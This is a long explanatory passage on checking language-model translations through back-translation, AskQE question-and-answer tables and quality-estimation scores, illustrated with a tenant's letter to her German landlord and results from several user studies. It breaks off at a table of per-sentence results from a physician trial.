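Survey researchers used back-translation with human translators long before this. To ask the same questions in two countries, they have one bilingual person translate the questionnaire and a second, who has not seen the original, translate it back. The psychologist Richard Brislin described the method in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970). He also warned that back-translation can make a translation look better than it is, because a skilled back-translator may make sense of a badly written translation,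 or the two translators may share the same habits for words that have no real equivalent.

With a language model, it is easy to break the rule about the second person by accident. The tenant may ask in the same chat, "What does the German letter say?" The model generates its answer from the whole conversation, which includes her sentence "I will transfer the full rent by 15 October". Because that sentence is a very likely translation of the German, the model may repeat it even if the letter says "ab dem" ("from the"). The answer would then match her request, and she would not notice the mistake.

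The back-translation therefore needs a fresh request that leaves out her instructions, earlier drafts and any notes the assistant has stored about her. Even a heading such as "letter asking to pay the rent by 15 October" would reveal what the letter is meant to say. In an experiment with operator manuals, Oksanen also kept the original from the back-translator but did not measure how much difference this made, so the main reason for the rule is how such models generate text.

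Withholding all context from the back-translator will produce more false alarms, since lack of context turned "banco" into "bench". A sensible compromise is to give the back-translator only what the landlord will have, which is the whole letter at once and, if it answers his earlier messages, those messages too. If the German is unclear to a reader with that much information, it may be unclear to Mr Wagner too, and the alarm is not really false.

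A fresh request also won't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. If a model treats "eventuell" as meaning "eventually", it will do so in every conversation. A second model from another developer might not make the same mistake. In the invented example, suppose that two back-translators make their mistakes independently and the tenant looks at every sentence where either back-translation shows a difference. Both would hide the same error only 4% of the time, and the chance of a hidden error in a 20-sentence letter would fall from 33% to 8%. She would also get about five false alarms per letter instead of three. Real models are trained on much of the same text, so the gain would be smaller.

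### Do language models repair errors on the way back?

A back-translator that has never seen the original can still guess what a text was supposed to say. Oksanen, who works on agricultural machinery at the Technical University of Munich, measured how often this happens in operator manuals. Manufacturers publish these manuals in 20 or more languages and rarely have a reviewer for each, so having one English-speaking engineer check them all by back-translation would be convenient.

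Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in existing translations in 24 languages, one per passage. For example, a service interval of 30 hours became 300 hours, and "must" became "should". A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the passages into English without access to the English manual. Its instructions included "Do not correct, complete or improve the content." Oksanen tested the model as released and again after training it on other manuals from the same manufacturer. The table gives the share of errors still visible in the English.

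| Planted error | Original model | After training on manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70% | 60% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |
| "Not" removed | 85% | 66% |
| All of these | 87% | 67% |

The specialised model's translations hid most of the weakened obligations. In one case, the altered Estonian said that used oil *should* be collected, but the model translated it as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." Oksanen read a sample without knowing which version had produced each translation, and found the weakened obligation in all nine passages from the original model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

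The training taught the model what manuals usually say. In 40% of the training pairs where the English had an obligation such as "must", a faithful translation of the other language would not have contained one, often because that language used a plain imperative. The model learned to write "must" anyway. It did this most in passages close to its training text, but even in new text the share of weakened obligations that stayed visible in the back-translation fell from 94% to 42%. Its score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a builder who chose a back-translator by that score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

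Letters to landlords are also predictable. If the tenant's letter contains "Bitte berechnen Sie mir eine Mahngebühr", with "eine" instead of "keine", it asks Mr Wagner to charge her a fee. Hardly anyone writes that, so a model that relies on what such letters usually say could well return "Please do not charge me a fee". The stranger the error, the more likely the model is to correct it.

Skorobogat and colleagues are much more optimistic. They sent English texts through chains of four languages and back, and wrote 60 extra sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and other features that had caused trouble in earlier round trips. Inspecting the results by hand, they found that the stronger models often preserved an awkward or overly literal translation instead of repairing it, because the models were instructed to translate faithfully. They conclude that the classical objections largely no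 longer apply to such models.

Their evidence doesn't quite support that for a single letter. They planted no errors, so they could not count how many disappeared. Their main statistical argument is that models ranked in nearly the same order on the difficult sentences as on the rest of the test, which again concerns whole systems. Preserving clumsy wording in translation is also easier than preserving the absurdity of a request. Still, the two studies agree more than they seem to. Oksanen's original model, which was told to translate faithfully and had no special training, kept 87% of the errors visible. A newer and much larger model might do better, but Oksanen tested only this small one.

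Neither study shows whether translating back hides a model's own errors. The errors in Oksanen's study came from simple rules and a different model. A model's own mistakes reflect how it interprets words, as with "eventuell", so it may be more likely to reverse them when translating back than planted ones. If so, 87% is too optimistic for an assistant that checks its own letters.

How well a round trip works also depends on the language. In the test by Skorobogat and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced acceptable round trips for 97% of texts on chains of widely used languages such as German and Polish, but for 59% on the African and South American chains, which included Hausa and Guarani. The next best model scored 32% on those. A single round trip is easier than a chain of four languages, and Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený found in *M-GATE* (2026) that newer models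 are narrowing the gap. But a user who writes in Guarani should still expect many more mismatches, and their causes will be harder to identify.

### More confidence, but not better messages

Even a faithful back-translation helps only if people use it well. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 52 English speakers who used machine translation to write messages in Czech or Estonian. Each participant saw up to 70 screenshots of web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. They typed each message in English in their own words, watched the translation appear, and reworded the English as often as they liked. For each form, the software randomly showed or withheld a back-translation and two other aids. At the end, participants rated their trust in the translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers later rated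 its quality. The researchers analysed 2,486 completed messages.

People were about 0.6 points more confident when they had a back-translation, but quality hardly changed. The average quality rating ranged from 4.19 to 4.26 with a back-translation and from 4.12 to 4.17 without one, depending on which other aids were available. The difference was not statistically significant.

The drafts help explain why. For about three messages in ten, the participant had written at least one complete earlier version, which Zouhar and colleagues could compare with the final one. When back-translation was the only aid, rewording made the Czech or Estonian match the English better, by 0.33 points, but the new English matched the intended message less well, by 0.24 points. The net gain was 0.10 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

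Some rewordings clearly helped, but at least one made the translation worse. One participant asked why they could not pay "by mobile", and the Czech translation was about paying *for* a mobile. Changing the phrase to "from my mobile" fixed it. Another participant changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", which replaced a correct translation with one that described the ID as obsolete.

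More confidence is fine if the translation is good, and most of these were. But across the whole experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14), so people were not very good at telling which of their messages had been translated well. The systems are also several years old, and average quality was already above 4, which left little room for improvement.

Back-translation has done better at helping people decide whether to send a message or hold it, which the experiment described above did not test. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, it improved decisions more than any other aid, and in a trial with physicians it exposed a critical error more often than automatic quality scores did. It may be more useful for stopping a bad letter than for improving one.

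### What to do about a mismatch

When the tenant finds a difference, the obvious response is to ask for a new translation and repeat until the back-translation looks right. This works for ordinary sentences, but it fails for the ones that most need checking. Suppose a phrase is so hard that the assistant gets it wrong nine times out of ten, and the other rates are as before. The chance that a clean result is still wrong is then

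$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.85} \approx 68\%$$

When she tries again and again, she is mostly searching for a version whose error doesn't show in the back-translation. After a second mismatch on the same phrase, the assistant should explain the difficulty in her language, as it did with "Mahngebühr", or suggest that she ask someone who reads German.

The tenant could also have a model compare the texts and look only at the differences it reports. For numbers and units, a simple program can compare the letter directly with her request, without any back-translation. In Oksanen's test, such a program caught every changed number and unit, although it also flagged harmless differences in how languages write thousands. Comparing meaning is harder. Oksanen asked Clef, a model built to make yes-or-no decisions, whether each back-translation meant the same as the original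 English. Clef treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, so it would have missed changes that the back-translations showed. For promises and requests, the tenant should read the back-translated sentence herself.

The assistant should present the back-translation as a translation of the German letter, made without reference to the user's request, and should not polish the wording. "I get my wages this month delayed" is clumsy, but it shows her that the German is about late wages. Polishing it would give the model another chance to write what she expected to read.

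## Checking the translation with questions and answers

A back-translation helps the tenant only if she notices that "by 15 October" has become "from 15 October". She probably will in a three-sentence letter, but she could miss it in a two-page one. She could instead ask specific questions, such as when she will transfer the rent, and check whether her request and the translation give the same answer. Doctors do something similar when they ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words.

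*Just Ask! Evaluating Machine Translation by Asking and Answering Questions* (Krubiński, Ghadery and colleagues, 2021) automated this kind of check to compare translation systems. Its questions came from a correct human translation, which the tenant doesn't have. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) took the questions from the original text instead and answered them from a back-translation.

### How AskQE works

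AskQE checks one sentence at a time:

1. A language model lists the simple facts in the original. For "I will transfer the full rent by 15 October", it might list "The writer will transfer the full rent" and "The transfer will happen by 15 October".
2. A smaller model compares each fact with the sentence and drops those that the sentence doesn't support, such as "The rent is due on 15 October". In the researchers' main test, about 3.1 facts out of 3.6 survived.
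3. A language model writes questions based on the sentence and the remaining facts.
4. The same model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
5. A program measures how similar the two answers are.

The score for a sentence with N questions is the average similarity:

$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(a_i, b_i)$$

Here a is the answer from the original, b is the answer from the back-translation, and D measures how similar they are. Ki and colleagues tried five measures, including word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, so it runs from 0 to 1.

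Suppose the tenant's letter contains the critical error "ab dem 15. Oktober" but gets the request about the fee right. The back-translation reads "I will transfer the full rent from 15 October. Please do not charge me a reminder fee." With two invented questions for each sentence, the result could be:

| Question | Her request | Back-translation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the writer transfer? | full rent | full rent | 1 |
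| When will the writer transfer it? | by 15 October | from 15 October | 0.67 |
| What should the landlord not charge? | late fee | reminder fee | 0.5 |
| Should the landlord charge a fee? | no | no | 1 |

The promise averages 0.83 and the request about the fee averages 0.75, so the sentence with the critical error gets the better score. The difference between "by" and "from" is one word in three, while the difference between "late" and "reminder" is one word in two, and word overlap doesn't measure which difference matters more. The tenant could tell from the table, but not from the scores, that the second row is the serious one.

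The wording of a question can also hide an error. If the model had asked "By what date will the writer transfer the rent?", both answers would have been "15 October". "What should the landlord not charge?" has the same weakness. If the letter had said "eine" instead of "keine", and so asked for the fee, a model might still answer "reminder fee", and only the yes-or-no question would expose the mistake. About 16% of the questions in the researchers' main test asked whether something was true. *AskQE-BinaryQA*, another developer's extension of the software, converts open questions into yes-or-no ones to make the answers easier to compare. An assistant still needs some open questions, because "no" alone wouldn't tell the tenant what the letter promises instead.

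### Planted errors

To test the method, Ki and colleagues built a dataset called ContraTICO. They started with 971 English sentences, mostly about COVID-19, and existing translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to alter each translation in eight ways, one at a time. They classed five of these changes as minor: a misspelling, a change of word order, a synonym, a change of intensity (such as "very high" for "high") and an added detail that was already implied. The other three were classed as critical: an added detail that changes the meaning, an omission, and an alteration such as a reversed negation.

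One of the English sentences reports that 2,692 patients had an underlying health condition or risk factor and 4,470 had none. The altered Spanish moved the negation, which swapped the two groups. Asked how many patients had such a condition, the model answered 2,692 from the original and 4,470 from the back-translation. Someone who skimmed the back-translation could easily miss the swap, because all the figures are still there.

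Average word overlap was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings, so the score separates the most harmless errors from the most obvious critical ones. It is much worse at separating harmful additions from harmless ones. In a separate comparison, added details that changed the meaning averaged 0.809, and harmless ones averaged 0.814. That difference is too small to base a decision on, although Ki and colleagues write that AskQE can detect the harmful additions.

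This is probably because every question comes from the original, so an addition can affect the score only if it ends up in one of the answers. If the assistant adds "Ich bin mit der Miete im Verzug" ("I am in default with the rent") to the tenant's letter, no question will be about default. A builder could fix this by also running the check in reverse, taking questions from the back-translation and looking for the answers in her request. "What is the writer in default with?" has no answer there, which suggests that the assistant added something.

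The ContraTICO scores also slightly overstate how well the method works. Ki and colleagues tried 15 combinations of language model and question-writing method on this same dataset, and kept one partly because it separated minor from critical errors well.

### Natural errors

A harder test used BioMQM, a collection of machine-translated medical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors. Ki and colleagues ran AskQE on 5,216 translations from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Average word overlap fell from 0.736 for translations with only negligible errors to 0.688 for those with critical ones, a difference of about 0.05. In the test with planted errors, the difference between misspellings and altered meanings was 0.32.

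They also simulated users who accept or reject each translation. The correct decision was to reject a translation if the professionals had marked any error in it as major or critical, and otherwise to accept it. A statistical procedure split the AskQE scores into a high group and a low group, and the simulated user rejected translations in the low group. These decisions were correct 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for decisions based on a direct comparison of the original with the back-translation, and 63.77% and 59.57% for decisions based on two widely used automatic quality scores.

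AskQE comes out ahead, but other figures in the paper suggest that it did so by accepting nearly everything. The translations it judged wrongly contained 2,102 of the 2,126 major errors and 138 of the 141 critical errors. All of these translations should have been rejected, so AskQE must have accepted them. Another rule, which rejected a translation only if about five answers differed, was right 74.19% of the time. Translations had only 3.4 questions on average, so that rule can't have rejected many. A user who accepted every translation would probably have been right about 75% of the time too.

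A stricter rule, which rejected a translation if even one answer differed, didn't help. Only 42.16% of its decisions were correct, presumably because answers often differ harmlessly, like "late fee" and "reminder fee". A builder should therefore use AskQE to show the tenant the differences, not to decide for her whether the letter can be sent.

### If the back-translation hides the error

AskQE checks the tenant's request against a back-translation of the German, not the German itself. If the back-translation repairs an error, both answers agree and the table doesn't show the error. Ki and colleagues assumed that a good translation system was unlikely to repair errors and would at worst add new ones, which would only make the user too cautious.

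They checked the assumption by showing GPT-4 the correct translation, the altered one and the back-translation, and asking whether the planted error was still identifiable in the back-translation. On average, it was identifiable for 88% of harmful additions, 87% of omissions and 90% of alterations. The lowest figure was 83%, for omissions in Tagalog. These results are close to the 87% that Oksanen found with a small model and agricultural manuals. Back-translation usually preserved a planted error, but roughly one critical error in eight vanished, which is too many to ignore. The share that vanishes in real use could be higher, since GPT-4 had the correct translation to compare with and, as in Oksanen's test, the errors were planted.

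For the tenant to catch an error, it must survive the back-translation, a question must bring it out, and she must notice that the answers differ. If the chances of these are v, t and n, she catches it with probability

$$v \times t \times n$$

If she only reads the back-translation and notices a fraction r of the visible errors, she catches v × r of all errors. The questions help only if t × n is greater than r. For example, with invented numbers, if v is 88% and t and n are both 90%, she catches 71% of errors with the table. If she reads a long back-translation instead and notices 70% of the visible errors, she catches 62%, so the table is better. In a three-sentence letter, she might notice 95% of the visible errors and so catch 84% of all errors without any questions.

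Questions are therefore more useful for long texts, but a long text produces too many of them. At 3.4 questions per sentence, a 20-sentence letter would give her 68 rows to read. The assistant could show only the rows about promises, amounts, dates and requests, plus any others where the answers differ.

The assistant could also skip the back-translation and have a model answer the questions directly from the German. Ki and colleagues tried this, and it was worse at separating minor from critical errors. The similarity measure may have been the problem, because it had to compare English answers with answers in other languages and gave very low scores, between 0.16 and 0.26, even when the only planted error was a misspelling. A current model can read the German and answer in the tenant's own language, which removes one translation. It could still misread "eventuell", and, like a back-translator,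 it should not see her request.

### Four kinds of help compared

The same three researchers then tested whether question tables help people. In the experiment described earlier, English speakers decided whether to share or hold 20 Spanish translations, first without help and then with one of four aids:

- Highlighted errors: an automatic system coloured suspect words in the Spanish text.
- Model explanations: Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, assessed the translation, with instructions to use fewer than three sentences.
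- Back-translation by Google Translate.
- Question tables made with AskQE, with about 2.7 questions per sentence. Matching answers were orange and differing ones blue.

Ki and colleagues excluded one of the 73 participants for failing both attention checks. That left 18 people for each aid, and each group made 360 decisions with its aid.

| | Highlighted errors | Model explanations | Back-translation | Question tables |
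|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the aid | 59.3% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy with the aid | 64.7% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| Good translations approved | 75.3% | 70.9% | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| Bad translations held | 54.6% | 68.1% | 62.2% | 68.7% |
| Over-reliance (right, then wrong) | 10.0% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Under-reliance (wrong both times) | 25.6% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 15.3% |

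People with question tables made the most accurate decisions, but they had also been the most accurate before they saw the tables. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for the back-translation group. The final difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either method. Confidence-weighted accuracy also rose by similar amounts, from 0.282 to 0.488 with question tables and from 0.188 to 0.388 with back-translation.

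Ki and colleagues found that question tables differed significantly from both highlights and explanations. But their standard errors are those you would get by treating all 360 decisions in a group as independent, even though each person made 20 of them. They also report wider confidence intervals, which seem to treat each person as one observation. Based on those intervals, the question tables' lead over highlights is probably real, but their lead over explanations could easily be due to chance.

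### Changes of mind and bad letters sent

The over-reliance and under-reliance figures depend on whether people changed their minds after seeing the aid, so approving a bad translation both before and after counts as under-reliance. With question tables, 44 of the 55 decisions counted in the 15.3% under-reliance rate were of this kind.

Without an aid, participants approved 73.3% of the good translations and held back 50.9% of the bad ones, so on bad translations they did about as well as chance. With question tables, they still approved nearly a third of the bad translations. The groups given highlights, back-translation or question tables were each significantly better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones.

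Model explanations were the exception. People who read them held 68.1% of bad translations, almost the same share as with question tables, but approved fewer good ones than people had approved without help. The explanations seem to have made them more suspicious in general. If five of the tenant's next 100 letters were bad and she decided like the people in these groups, she would send one or two bad letters with either aid, but she would hold about 14 good letters with question tables and about 28 with explanations. If a bad letter could make her lose the flat and a delay does her almost no harm, the two aids are about equally good. For everyday messages, she would soon get tired of the explanations.

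Participants didn't notice this difference. They rated explanations, back-translations and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. One participant liked the explanations because they "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." This is risky because someone who knows no Spanish can't tell when the explanation is wrong. Ki and colleagues conclude that aids that let people compare texts themselves are better than aids that give a verdict. The over-reliance figures support this, but the comparable results on bad translations count against it. Either way, builders should not choose an aid by asking users how helpful they found it.

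Several features of the experiment probably favoured question tables. All the errors were planted and came from ContraTICO, the dataset the researchers had used to tune AskQE. Six of the ten bad translations contained altered meanings, the type AskQE detects best, and only one contained a harmful addition, which it often misses. No group decided twice without an aid, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look. The experiment also covered only one language pair, and machines translate Spanish well, so the results might hold for a letter in German but not for one in Tagalog.

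### Practice, and questions for the recipient

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn with practice where a translation system fails. Forty-five participants saw English machine translations of French speech, each with a question about the content. They could spend points to have individual sentences retranslated professionally, and they earned points if a computer could then answer the question correctly.

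As they worked through 16 questions, people with intermediate or fluent French became better at choosing which sentences to retranslate. The 13 people with only basic French did not improve, and they tended to pay to retranslate more sentences than they needed. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the tenant won't learn to spot the assistant's weak points just by using it often.

In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had the recipients answer the questions, so the check did not depend on a back-translation, which can hide errors. In their experiment, 174 people recorded short requests in English, such as booking a taxi or describing symptoms. One of four systems translated each request into Portuguese, and a native Portuguese speaker answered up to ten questions about it. A bilingual person marked the answers and gave the translation an overall score. The senders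 rated the translation's usability before and after seeing these results.

Ratings fell in every group of speakers after the results came in, most of all among native Hindi speakers, from 3.76 to 3.35 out of 5. The final ratings correlated at 0.63 with the share of correct answers and at 0.56 with the bilingual person's overall score. Automatic quality scores had weaker correlations, from 0.42 to 0.49. The two higher correlations are partly due to the senders having seen the answers and the overall score before giving their final ratings. Usable translations could also contain errors. Among those that senders rated 4 or higher, recipients got about 9% of the questions wrong, and for the tenant, one of those questions could be about when the rent is due.

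Mr Wagner won't answer ten questions about a letter, but he might answer one, so the tenant could end with "Please let me know when you expect to receive the rent." The question has to be open, because if she only asks him to confirm the date, he may write "Confirmed" without saying what he understood. If he replies that he expects it some time after 15 October, she will know the letter was wrong and can still correct it.

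## Showing quality scores and marking likely errors

With a back-translation or a table of answers, the tenant still has to judge for herself whether the translation is correct. An assistant could instead show a score beside each sentence, such as "92% likely to be correct", or mark the words most likely to be wrong. Such scores come from *quality estimation*, which automatically scores a translation without comparing it to a correct human translation.

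### Where a confidence figure comes from

A trained quality-estimation model predicts how a human rater would score a translation. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built one in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* by adapting Google's open language model Gemma 3 to output a single number instead of text, then training it on public human ratings. Such models are less reliable for languages with few human-rated translations. An overall score can also stay high when a long, well-written passage contains one wrong preposition.

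A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini three prompts for each text. With the first, the model compares the translation with the original to find changes of meaning. With the second, it sees only the translation and checks grammar and style. With the third, it checks whether names and terms stay the same throughout the document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative of the total severity, so a builder can trace a low score to particular errors. In one German text, the model used the first prompt to find "Tradition der Pilger" ("tradition of the pilgrims") where the Czech was about a tradition of making metal files.

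Judges of this kind can be biased. The same system ranked human translations written from scratch about 13th on average, behind many machine translation systems, while machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the system may reward polish or penalise translators who depart from the structure of the original. If the second explanation is right, such a judge could wrongly flag natural German that doesn't follow the tenant's wording.

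The translating model's own *token probabilities* cost almost nothing extra. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A common score is the average log-probability of the T tokens it chose:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the tenant's request and y is the German text. The score measures how likely the model was to produce that wording. Suppose the model gives "bis" 50% and "spätestens" 45% after "Ich überweise die volle Miete". Both lead to a promise to pay by the date, so the low figure for "bis" reflects a choice between two good wordings. A model that wrongly treats "eventuell" as meaning "eventually" may give it a very high probability, and a critical error would then get a reassuring score.

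The assistant can also *state its confidence* when asked. It generates "95%" the same way it generates the letter, so the number has no fixed connection to the token probabilities. To find out how reliable such statements are, a builder would have to collect many of them and check how often the translations were right. If someone asks in the same chat, the answer also depends on the tenant's instructions and the assistant's earlier claims, as with a back-translation.

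*Agreement among several translations* is the remaining source. If the assistant translates the request five times and gets "bis zum 15. Oktober" four times and "ab dem 15. Oktober" once, the date needs checking. But five translations from one model can all make the same mistake, such as using "eventuell" (possibly) for "eventually", and two translations that differ in every word can both be right. Comparing meanings instead of words reduces false alarms about different wording, but it doesn't catch mistakes that all the translations share.

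### Turning a score into a label

A score of 84 out of 100 looks more precise than it is. In *Hy-MT3*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten professional annotators rate 651 translations between English and Chinese. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. Tencent's automatic scorer had a standard deviation of only 3.31 points over ten runs, but it ranked two translations in the same order as the experts' final scores in only 59.91% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator.

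A label such as "check this sentence" hides the false precision, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Suppose a builder has 1,000 translated sentences, of which 50 contain a critical error. These numbers are invented:

| Score | Correct | Critical error | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 80–89 | 180 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 60–79 | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| Below 60 | 10 | 15 | 60% |

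The assistant could put the label on every sentence that scores below 60, below 80 or below 90:

| Cut-off | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| 90 | 40 | 10 | 250 |

If a false alarm costs the user €1 and a missed error €100, the total costs for the three cut-offs are €3,510, €2,070 and €1,250, so 90 is the best cut-off. If a missed error costs only €5, the totals are €185, €170 and €300, and 80 is best. A builder therefore has to decide how bad each mistake is before choosing the cut-off.

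Researchers often assess yes-or-no labels with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. The three cut-offs score 0.40, 0.38 and 0.26, so a builder who maximised MCC would choose the cut-off of 60 and miss 35 of the 50 errors.

For some sentences, no cut-off score is safe. In the earlier example, the clause admitting that the tenant was in default was worth flagging if the chance of a problem was above one in 300. Even among the highest-scoring sentences here, one in 71 has a critical error, a rate well above that threshold. The assistant should therefore keep restating promises and admissions in her own language, even when they score well.

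A cut-off may also stop working when the texts or the raters change. For this reason, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, looked for a scorer whose MCC stayed nearly the same over a wide range of cut-offs, even if another scorer had a slightly higher peak. This also makes sense for an assistant, because its users will write about subjects that the builder never tested.

### How accurate current scorers are

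WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs competitions for automatic scorers. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) rates scorers on single passages by roughly how often they agree with a human about which of two translations is better, or that the two are equal. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs for scorers that did not see a correct translation.

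| Scorer | How it works | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompts GPT-4.1 mini ten times per passage | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Trained on human ratings | 0.524 |
| Polycand-2 | Trained; also sees two other translations | 0.506 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained; sees only the translation | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted with a standard request | 0.489 |
| COMETKiwi | Trained, from 2022 | 0.484 |
| UvA-MT | Token probabilities | 0.464 |

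Even the best of these scorers failed to match the human's judgment on nearly half the pairs. The passages were deliberately difficult, and many pairs probably differed only slightly, so the scorers may do better at telling a good letter from a terrible one. Sentinel-cand's result is still worrying, because it did slightly better than COMETKiwi without using the original text, which is needed to check whether the meaning survived. COMETKiwi used both texts. Such scores may largely measure how good the translation looks by itself, so a phrase like "ab dem 15. Oktober", which reads well, could score well even if its meaning is wrong.

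GPT-4.1 ranked whole translation systems better than any other scorer, with 0.849 on a similar scale. As with back-translation, a method that is excellent for choosing a system can still be poor for checking one translated letter.

In 2026, scorers based on language models did much better than COMETKiwi, a small trained model from 2022. Zheng and colleagues reproduce WMT's 2026 results for eight language pairs, which measure how closely differences between scores follow differences between human ratings. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a correlation of 0.736 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, compared with 0.426 for COMETKiwi. These figures can't be compared with those from 2025 because the measure and the texts had changed, but a builder who still uses a small trained model from 2022 has a clear reason to replace it.

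#### Critical errors

Overall scores don't show how many dangerous mistakes a scorer finds. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if English–German translations contained a serious error. GPT-4o's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.95 on one set of 1,000 translations but 0.33 on another set, from WMT's 2021 competition. Training GPT-4o mini on about 170,000 labelled examples raised its result on the second set from 0.30 to 0.51, the highest of any model.

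The easier set comes from *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), which planted errors in translations and had people check the labels. The harder set consists of translated Wikipedia comments, and people had labelled about 28% of the translations as wrong. Chopra and colleagues attribute the difference to subtler changes of meaning in the harder set and less ambiguous labels in the easier one. Some of the apparent failures on the Wikipedia comments may therefore be the raters' mistakes. Even so, a builder who tests a scorer only on planted errors could expect near-perfect results in use and get mediocre ones. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may do better on both sets.

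#### Less-resourced languages

Quality scoring is also harder for languages with little text and few human ratings. Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could find catastrophic translations, which a human had rated below 10 out of 100. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of catastrophic translations caught. The human column shows how well a second annotator's ratings identified the same translations.

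| Language | Second human | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | COMETKiwi | Scorer that saw only the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% | 58% | 18% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 74% | 55% | 8% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 23% | 14% | 14% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 54% | 41% | 26% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 15% | 13% | 13% |

In Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, the most common catastrophic error was text in the wrong language, dialect or script, which the human detected far more reliably than the scorers did. Claude 4's 77% for Arabic is barely better than the 76% from a scorer that was given only the original text. Calling every translation catastrophic would also get 76% if about 61% of them were. In Russian, the second human did no better than the scorer given only the original, so people disagreed about which translations were catastrophic.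 Lavie and colleagues also chose the best cut-off for each scorer after seeing the human ratings, which a builder can't do for new letters.

Using a single cut-off for all languages is also risky. *XQ-MEval* (2026) reports evidence that automatic scores are biased between languages even when the translations are equally good. A label based on one cut-off could therefore warn users of one language about nearly every sentence and users of another about almost none. Setting a separate cut-off for each language would fix this, but it requires rated examples. Garland and Berger had none for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they damaged 1,000 passages with random omissions, insertions and punctuation errors and treated another 1,000 as correct. They describe this substitute as nowhere near equivalent to real data. An assistant that has no tested cut-off for a language should leave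 out the label, because users would take the absence of a warning as a sign that the text is correct.

### The physician trial

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether quality labels help people who can't read the translation. The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 English sentences from six real emergency department discharge notes, each with a Chinese translation by Google Translate. For each translation, the physicians decided whether to give it to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the note with the patient, and to ignore legal concerns.

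All the physicians first judged the 28 translations without help. Then 30 of them judged the same translations again with a quality label, and the other 35 did so with a back-translation, also by Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians had already decided which translations conveyed the meaning and how much harm each could do.

The labels came from COMET-QE, a trained model from 2021 whose scores run from −1 to 1. The researchers chose two cut-offs based on a bilingual physician's assessments of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. Translations scoring above 0.101 were labelled as consistent with the original, those between 0.072 and 0.101 as retaining most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as missing significant parts. A change of 0.03 could therefore move a sentence from the best label to the worst, and 125 sentences is a small sample for setting cut-offs so close together.

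The labels were right more often than not, but they were too generous:

| Label | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate to life-threatening risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Most meaning retained | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Significant parts missing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Two of the nine harmful translations got the best label, and only two got the worst.

Physicians with labels nevertheless made better decisions overall. Their confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6, while the back-translation group's rose from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures seem to be scores on a scale from −1 to +1, multiplied by 100. The label group started slightly higher, but that explains less than half of the final gap. Seeing the same sentences twice probably doesn't explain the improvement either, because the back-translation group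 also saw them twice and barely improved.

The results for individual sentences point the other way. Mehandru and colleagues published these for a sample of seven:

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
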